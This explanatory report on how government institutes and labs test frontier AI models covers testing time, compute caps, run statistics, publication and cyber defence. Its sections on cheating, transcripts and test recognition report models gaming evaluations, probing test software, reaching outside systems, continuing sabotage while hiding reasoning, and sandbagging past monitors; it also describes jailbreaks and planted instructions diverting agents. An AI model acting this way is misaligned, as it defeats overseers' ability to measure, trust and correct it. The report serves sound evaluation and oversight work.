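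Later in 2026, the time testers had before a release varied. SecureBio had an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra at least 18 days before its November release, but ITPro reported that the UK institute got no time with Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that limited time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis.

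### A testing calendar

The illustrative calendar below shows how a testing body could use 20 working days, and which parts of the programme would probably remain if it had only five.

| Work | With 20 days | With 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Check access, tools and task set-up | Days 1–2 | Day 1 |
| Run the existing tests with a low computing cap | Days 3–4 | Day 1 |
| Give the hardest tasks long, repeated runs | Days 5–11 | Days 2–3 |
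| Build new tests for unexpected abilities | Days 5–11 | Dropped |
| Read transcripts and rerun faulty tasks | Days 8–14 | Day 4 |
| Retest the final version or a repaired safeguard | Days 15–17 | Dropped |
| Write and check the final report | Days 18–20 | Day 5 |

New tests are among the first things evaluators drop when time is short. Apollo Research got its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

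Long agent tests are also at risk of being unfinished at release. The UK institute completed four non-agentic tests of how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but it could not complete the agentic ones, so it knew less about whether Astra could evade monitoring in practice.

Repeated runs are probably the easiest part of testing to cut unnoticed, because a success rate from three runs looks much like one from 30. Testers should therefore always publish the number of runs.

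Testers should also warn the developer as soon as they find a serious problem, because some fixes take much longer than others. OpenAI fixed one set of security flaws within one business day of being told, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025). SecureBio waited a week for a new version of GPT-6.2 Astra after reporting that the model had stopped refusing some dangerous requests. With a five-day testing window, that version would have arrived after the launch.

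### More computing, higher scores

*Test-time compute* is the computing a model may use while working on a task, and evaluators usually cap it at a number of tokens. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models could complete longer tasks when the institute raised the cap. On its narrow cyber tasks, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

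The higher cap also made the models seem to improve faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper than at the lower cap. The institute had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower cap, and a trend 60% steeper would double roughly every three months. The conversion is approximate because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period. A government that planned its defences around the lower-cap trend could have them ready far too late.

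A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long ones. About 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only by models with at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. A model that fails under a lower cap may simply have run out of tokens.

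*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the study, compares models on seven benchmarks and shows that extra computing doesn't help everywhere. For four of them, the table shows the average gain from raising the usual published cap. Six models each attempted every task in these four benchmarks ten times.

| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain |
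|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The usual cap for SWE-Bench Pro was already high, so there was little left to gain. Scores on HealthBench barely improved even though its usual cap was very low. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

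Some of the gains also depend on help that a real user might not have. In half of the runs on these benchmarks, the software told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The cyber tests always gave feedback, which is fairly realistic, because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

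A small test can quickly show that a new model is better than the last one. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, so it could use over 1,000 times as many tokens. But the paper also reports that it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so a small test can't show that a dangerous task is beyond the model.

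### How many runs are enough

In April 2026 a model completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. Its true success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of runs, could be well above or below 30%. A *95% Wilson interval* gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

1. If the true rate is p, the observed rate over n runs has a standard error, or typical random variation, of √(p(1 − p)/n).
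2. The interval includes every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate.
3. If p is 11%, the standard error is about 9.9 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is about 19. The observed 30% is 19 points away, so 11% is at the edge of the interval.
4. If p is 60%, the standard error is about 15.5 points, and 1.96 times that is about 30. The observed 30% is 30 points away, so 60% is at the other edge.

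The true rate could therefore be from about 11% to 60%. The result shows that the model can complete the attack, but gives little indication of how reliably it can do so.

When every run fails, the calculation is simpler. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 26%, so after ten failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, because testers only need to know how high the rate could be. The table gives more examples.

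| Result | True rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 11% to 60% |
| 9 in 30 | 17% to 48% |
| 30 in 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 0 in 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 in 30 | Up to 10% |
| 0 in 100 | Up to 3% |

Even 30 failures in a row are not very reassuring, because an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row.

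Comparisons between models need even more care. A newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three of ten for the first version. But if the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would still be split at least this unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. The difference alone is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, though it probably was, because it also completed a second range that the first version had failed to complete.

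More runs on the same network also don't show how a model performs on other networks. If testers have time for 100 runs and want to know how the model performs in general, they learn more from ten runs on each of ten networks than from 100 runs on one.

### When to stop a test

Testers usually fix the number of runs in advance, so they may spend half their budget on questions that a model always gets right. The UK institute built its optstop tool to avoid this waste. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool tracks a *credible interval*, the range that probably contains the model's true score given the results so far. The tool does this for repeated runs of one task and for whole groups of tasks.

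Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a target the testers chose beforehand, or when it has stopped changing. Neither rule depends on whether the score is good or bad. A tester who stopped as soon as the results looked safe would make models seem safer than they are. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

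In the institute's trials, optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the tool, gives an example with 200 questions, each run ten times. Cuts of that size would reduce those 2,000 runs to between 60 and 860.

Those trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which have fairly short questions. The same savings are unlikely on a cyber range where testers can do only ten runs to begin with. A cautious team can first use the tool's "shadow mode", which runs the full test and reports how much early stopping would have saved.

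### Cheating

More runs do not make a result more reliable if the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. All the models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer.

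The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At those rates, an evaluation with 500 runs would contain about 40 to 70 attempts. The true rates may be higher because the automated monitor can miss attempts. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

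How testers count these runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

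METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded, partly from other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, but evaluators often don't have time.

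### Reading the transcripts

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor and has people review the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. AISI designed Transect, one of its transcript tools, to help reviewers follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the record.

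A reviewer may also find that a model failed because a tool was missing or the task was impossible, in which case the score is too low. One of AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible. The model tried so persistently to get around this that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but the score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure.

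Reviewers can't read every transcript, so they should read those from every important success, every run the monitor flags, and a random sample of the rest. The sample shows how much cheating the monitor misses. If reviewers find no cheating in 50 unflagged transcripts, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain it.

Reviewers also need the model's full reasoning, which they don't always get. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When it tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber attacks. When a testing body negotiates access, it should settle how much of the reasoning it will see, because it will have no time to argue about this during the tests.

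### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as those in AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026. The institute tested four Anthropic models in 297 scenarios, with each model acting as a research agent inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research on its own initiative.

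In a second test, the institute gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its output hid its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

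AISI warned against reading too much into these results, because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. This makes their good behaviour in the first test weaker evidence than it seems, though it does not prove that they made this distinction without being asked.

The number of scenarios is also small compared with real use. If a model committed no sabotage in 297 independent runs, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as 1%. A company that gave its agents 100,000 similar tasks might then see up to 1,000 cases. That limit holds only if the scenarios resemble the company's real work and the model behaves the same way in both.

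Testers can't reliably measure how often a model recognises a test by counting how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down.

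A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag in secret. The experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but not that it does so on its own.

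Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to deal with models that recognize when they are being tested. This includes "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings. Such access could help, but the analysis takes time and would be hard to fit into a one-week window.

### Five days and $25,000

Suppose a testing body has five working days, $25,000 for model usage and four people to read transcripts, and wants to measure only cyber capability. All the unit costs below are assumptions. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an online summary of research on cyber tests, gives an average cost of about $10 and a maximum of $60 for a run with up to 50 million tokens. The plan assumes $40 per long run, which is above the average because only the hardest puzzles get long runs. For each run on a cyber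 range, it assumes a cost close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 on the UK institute's hardest range.

| Work | Runs | Assumed cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs on 95 puzzles, twice each | 190 | $5 | $950 |
| Long runs on the 20 hardest puzzles, ten times each | 200 | $40 | $8,000 |
| Full attacks on one cyber range | 30 | $170 | $5,100 |
| Automated monitor for every transcript | 420 | $5 | $2,100 |
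| Reserve for faulty tasks or a new snapshot | – | – | $8,850 |
| **Total** | | | **$25,000** |

If all 30 range runs failed, the testers could report that the model's true success rate on that range was probably below 10%. The reserve would cover repeating all 30 runs on a later snapshot, plus about 90 long puzzle runs.

The testers would probably run out of time before they ran out of money. If the developer allowed only ten range runs at once, they would need three batches. These would take about two days at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours per run, but more than five days at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, and the testers would then miss the deadline. They should therefore start the range runs on the first day and negotiate for more simultaneous runs before asking for a bigger budget.

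Time to read transcripts would be just as limited. If each person could review 15 on day four, the team could read 60, and the 30 range runs would take up half of those. At the cheating rates AISI found, the 390 puzzle runs would contain about 30 to 55 attempts to cheat, so the team might not get through all the flagged runs, let alone a random sample. It would do better to cut some puzzle runs than to publish scores nobody had checked.

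Much longer tasks would raise these costs. At the price implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's range runs, a run of 1 billion tokens would cost about $2,300, or $69,000 for 30 runs.

### Ways to get results sooner

Automation can speed up testing, and evaluators already rely on it to run tests, mark answers and search transcripts, but people have to catch its mistakes. In the April sabotage tests, an automated marker reported some cases of spontaneous sabotage, but human reviewers found that all of them were marking errors. A model might also share the blind spots of the model it is marking. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, objected that much of Anthropic's evaluation consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision.

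A standing set of tests saves more time, because the team has already built the tasks, timed the experts and fixed most of the faults before a new model arrives. It might have helped Apollo Research with Opus 4.6. But models eventually solve the tests or learn the answers in training, so the team has to build new ones between releases.

Testers can also keep testing a model after its release. In 2024 AISI listed reasons to retest a model already in use, including major updates, new tools and outside discoveries that draw out more of its ability. Later tests can use higher computing caps as prices fall. If testers find a problem, the developer of a closed model can still tighten its safeguards, but it is too late to do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

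Longer windows would help most with new tests and retests, which testers cannot easily automate. Developers have reasonable objections to a longer wait. Companies now release models every month or two, so a 30-day wait would take up half or more of that cycle, and competitors that skipped the tests could launch first. Customers would also wait longer, including security teams that want to use new models to find flaws in their own software. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to allow for the American access period when they plan releases, and customers to prepare for delays.

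Giving testers more time doesn't have to delay a release. METR received its first snapshot of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI could finish its own work on the model during those four weeks. Testers who start early do have to repeat some tests on the final version.

Twenty working days of testing, starting with an early snapshot, would be a sensible norm for a model much more capable than the last one. A minor update could have a week, mostly for the standing tests. The testers and the developer should agree beforehand what happens if an important test is unfinished on the launch date. The developer could release the model to a small group of vetted users first, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and open it to everyone once the test result is available.

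## Reporting results to developers, governments and the public

Developers need test results detailed enough to reproduce a fault and early enough to fix it. Ministers need a judgement and a clear account of how sure the testers are. The public needs to know enough about the method to check the testers' claims. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes results on named models from several companies. The US centre also published evaluations until June 2026, when Trump administration officials told it to stop. It has since resumed publishing model results, but apparently only for Chinese models.

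### One finding for three audiences

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the UK institute found that the model often attacked outsiders without permission in simulated hacking tests. The table gives illustrative wording that testers could use to report such a finding to each audience.

| Audience | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The exact model version and settings, the scenarios, and full transcripts of the runs that ended in an attack |
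| Ministers | "This model is more likely than OpenAI's earlier ones to attack outsiders during a hacking task. We are confident of that comparison, but we don't know how often it would happen in real use. Departments should not give it such tasks with open internet access." |
| The public | The model's name, how the simulation worked, the number of runs, the fact that OpenAI's filters were off, and the main reasons for doubt |

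OpenAI needs the transcripts because its engineers can't tell from a score what to change. In software security, people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details only after a repair. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such methods could work for AI safeguards. But an attacker can often reword a jailbreak to get around a repair, so a useful report includes several versions of the attack. The same technique may also work on a rival's model, in which case testers have to warn the rival without revealing the first company's secrets.

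The developer should get the test results first, but the public shouldn't have to wait long. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentioned UK AISI's testing at launch. The institute's own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), came out with a technical report 25 days later, when customers were already using the model. A short summary on launch day, with the details to follow, would have been more useful to them.

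The best public example of a report to ministers is a four-page letter that the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's judgment that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This is clear enough for a busy minister to use, but methods that lack reliable proof could still probably work or probably fail. A minister should ask which the testers think is more likely.

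Andy Burnham's office published the letter the next day. That afternoon he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and the Prime Minister's Office repeated this call in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The timing suggests that the letter was partly meant for the public. Publication is good for openness, but officials may write more cautiously when they expect it, so ministers still need private advice.

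If an incident occurs during testing, testers should also report to the people it affects. NIST, NSA and CISA's voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It also defines a "near-miss" as an event that could easily have become an incident but didn't. Testers should report near-misses too, because they can reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt.

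### What testers can safely publish

The UK institute now publishes more about its testing than it first planned to. In February 2024 it did not plan to publish detailed results or methods because of the risk of manipulation, according to techUK (2024). A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass. By November 2024 the institute was publishing results for a named model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2026 it released a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, on the same day as its summary of the results.

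Publishing the method while keeping the test questions private removes most of the risk of manipulation. The table shows one way a testing body could treat different kinds of information.

| Information | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, scores and number of runs | With the result | Readers can't judge the claim without them |
| Computing cap, state of the safeguards and known test errors | With the result | Each can change the score a lot |
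| The existence of a weakness in a closed model's safeguards | After the repair | An early hint would tell attackers where to look |
| Private test questions | Not while the test is in use | Developers could train models on them |
| Working jailbreaks and dangerous laboratory instructions | Never | Attackers could use them directly |

Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed makes less sense with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. When the British and American testers assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they publicly reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyber attacks. The report warned potential users and gave attackers very little help.

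The Kimi K3 assessment also shows why the summary of a report needs as much care as the method. NIST opened by saying that the model performed "significantly below" the leading ones and reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack. It mentioned only in the detailed results that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A company with a weakly defended network would want to know that, but many readers will not read beyond the opening.

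In other respects the assessment is a good example of a quick public report. The testers called it preliminary and said they had run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They also said their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

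On 18 December 2025 the UK's AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined results from two years of testing. AISI wanted to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what the models could do. The report therefore focuses on how the best models have changed over time, and it often groups their results without naming them. For example, one chart gives results for the "five top-performing frontier models" on a test of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

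Non-specialists can easily follow the main findings. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. The government stressed that the report was not a forecast or an assessment of real-world risk and made no policy recommendations.

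Grouping results across companies suits government planning. A minister planning cyber defences needs to know how fast the best models are improving, but which company made them matters little. Companies may also share more with testers who don't turn every result into a public ranking.

A hospital choosing an AI supplier can't do much with the finding that protection "still varies across companies", because it needs to know which companies have weak protection. Withholding the names also reduces the pressure on those companies to improve. Naming them could attract attackers, but attackers can find a weak safeguard fairly easily by trying a few systems. The institute should usually name a developer once that developer has had time to fix its safeguards.

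The report also shows how quickly an annual publication can go out of date. By February 2026 the institute had already replaced the report's eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks with a much shorter one. The government said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but seven months later agents in one of those tests attacked real people. The government plans to publish the report regularly, so each edition should list earlier findings that no longer hold.

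In the meantime, the institute's posts on individual models fill many of the gaps. Some, including the September post on GPT-6 Astra, are unflattering to the developers, even though they give the institute access voluntarily.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The US centre, then called CAISI, published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study Chinese frontier models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, so outsiders could repeat those tests. The centre had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

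The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, these agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

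Choosing DeepSeek's most secure model for the security tests was fair to the company. However, three of the four American models were closed, and the filters that companies often add to closed models may explain part of the gap.

The centre also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its evidence for this was weaker. It had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, which doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general.

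Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". Remarks like this give readers another reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality. The best remedy is to publish the method in detail, so that readers don't have to trust a minister's summary. CAISI has done this fairly well. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, runs to 21 pages and has appendices on the evaluations.

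### The halt of June 2026

CAISI published further evaluations of Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the order. CAISI could continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

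The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. There was also a dispute over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

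The security concern is partly valid for unreleased American models. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a detailed report which model was most worth stealing, and published scores might help outsiders guess the classified threshold. The concern is much weaker for the kind of report the centre had been publishing, which covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's role in protecting infrastructure and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide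 when to share assessments with developers. If he is right, a developer might not receive the classified findings on its own model, and would then struggle to fix faults it didn't know about.

Publication resumed within weeks. The centre finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, as CAISI (2026) records. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, so it was not the first exception to the halt. NIST's page on the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't explain why the centre could publish it, but several things made it easier to allow:

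- The AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models.
- Moonshot AI, the model's developer, was about to release the parameters, so secrecy would have protected very little.
- AISI had already said that it intended to test Kimi K3, and it could have published its own results whatever Washington decided.

Budd's letter may also have helped, but the only evidence is that the centre released its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later.

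On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify blocking the centre's reports and to reply by 1 September. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, cited the Kimi K3 assessment, so he knew that some reports were coming out again, but he still objected to their content. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation had counted misleading political narratives, while the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only capabilities, safeguards and security. The AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish its findings on censorship "as appropriate", which gives officials some discretion, but Khanna is right that readers have lost information.

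The halt now seems to apply mainly to American models. In early December, NIST's news list for the centre showed an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, followed by the incident guidance and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Since the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the listed evaluations have included American models only for comparison, though the list may be incomplete. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the public was seeing only a small share of its results even before the halt.

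### Whether test results changed developers' decisions

Publishing a result is more useful if someone acts on it. Outsiders can't easily check totals such as the "dozens of vulnerabilities" that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding. They can check whether a result led to a particular decision, although the evidence varies a lot from one decision to the next.

| Decision | Evidence that a government test influenced it |
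|---|---|
| Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards (2025) | Strong: Anthropic credited the British and American testers' work |
| OpenAI retrained classifiers and changed a product (2025) | Strong: OpenAI credited the UK institute's reports |
| The Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline (June 2026) | Weak: the US centre seems to have tested them, but with little influence on the order |
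| OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Unclear: the government asked for the limit, but a request need not rest on a test |
| OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra's development (August 2026) | Weak: OpenAI cited its internal evaluations |
| OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" (September 2026) | Weak: the UK institute published its support three months later |

The evidence for the two strong cases comes from the companies' own accounts. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but they also admitted specific faults, which makes their accounts more believable. In these cases, the tests changed how the safeguards worked. None of the six cases clearly shows a government test delaying a release.

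The government could easily get too much credit for OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It reached this view after its own internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Before the launch, it settled on a "Critical" rating, based on automated benchmarks and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, confirmed the rating and described much stronger protections.

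Some of those protections were meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions, which the UK institute had tested for before the launch. The institute may well have influenced them, but OpenAI had another strong reason to add them, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

On 1 December the institute said that its hardest cyber test supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had already given both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This independent public confirmation is useful because it would make it harder for OpenAI to lower the rating quietly later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work by wrongly flagging it, which gives the company a commercial reason to lower the rating.

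The institute also judged the models against OpenAI's definition of "Critical". Other companies can set different thresholds, so ratings from different companies aren't comparable. A testing body could publish its own scale and place every model on it. Readers could then also see where it disagreed with a company. If the institute said a company had rated its model too low, that would be much better evidence of its independence than if the two agreed.

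### Proposals for developers' technical practice

A report on one model can help its developer fix that model, but many faults come from how companies develop and supervise their models. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI set out the technical practices and controls it thinks developers most urgently need. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. Testing a finished model shortly before release would catch these risks too late.

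The institute wants to develop the practices with companies and other governments, and hopes they could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It has relevant experience from attacking the monitoring systems that some frontier companies use internally, and published early lessons from that work in July.

Four days later, the US centre and two security agencies published their incident guidance, which is also voluntary. It includes specific practices, such as restricting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible and building a way to shut the agent down quickly. These are more useful than general principles because an outsider could check whether a company follows them.

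Working with companies should make the British proposals more practical, but the companies may resist whatever is expensive or slows them down. The institute could counter this by regularly publishing which developers follow each practice and whether anyone outside the company has checked. It would also list developers that refused to answer. It needs no new legal power to do this.

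## Turning test results into defence and resilience

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. To use this finding to protect real organisations, officials had to warn them, help them decide what to fix first, and get capable models to defenders before attackers had them. The organisations then had to make the repairs and check that they worked. Britain has published good evidence for parts of this process. The US has a more ambitious plan, but CISA, its civilian cyber defence agency, has lost about a third of its staff.

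### From a simulated attack to a real repair

The table shows who is mainly responsible for each step.

| Step | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Warn organisations | The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The US centre, CISA and the NSA |
| Decide what to fix first | Each department, with help from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre | CISA for civilian agencies, and a clearinghouse led by the Treasury |
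| Give defenders early access | Developers, at their own discretion | Developers and the government together |
| Repair the flaw | The software's maker and the system's owner | The software's maker and the system's owner |
| Check the repair | The system's owner | The system's owner |

The warnings came quickly in both countries. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April that Anthropic had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos. That spring, the UK institute and the NCSC published work on how defenders could use advanced models. dig.watch also mentions British preparations for a "vulnerability patch wave", presumably a rush of software updates as AI models find many flaws at once.

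A general warning is of limited use to a hospital's IT manager, who needs to know which of the hospital's machines an attacker could break into. One of the quickest ways to find out is to have a model similar to the attacker's look for weaknesses in them, which is why early access to such models matters.

Early access gives defenders only a short head start. AISI reported in July that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its cyber ranges as a closed model released seven months earlier. The gap can be shorter still. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed a 32-step attack once that month, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview could do it. Many organisations need longer than that to replace an old system.

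The final check is easy to skip. A good check would start the same agent from the same position, confirm that its earlier route no longer works, and then let it look for another.

### The institute's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of AISI's research platform. They worked on a separate copy of the platform that held no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to steal login details or reach other people's data.

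| Method | Human effort | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the platform's source code | Very little to start, but the most overall | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated |
| An agent attacks the copy on its own | Engineers first had to build the test | A serious flaw in how the platform kept users apart |
| A security researcher directs a model | The researcher approved every action | The same flaw |

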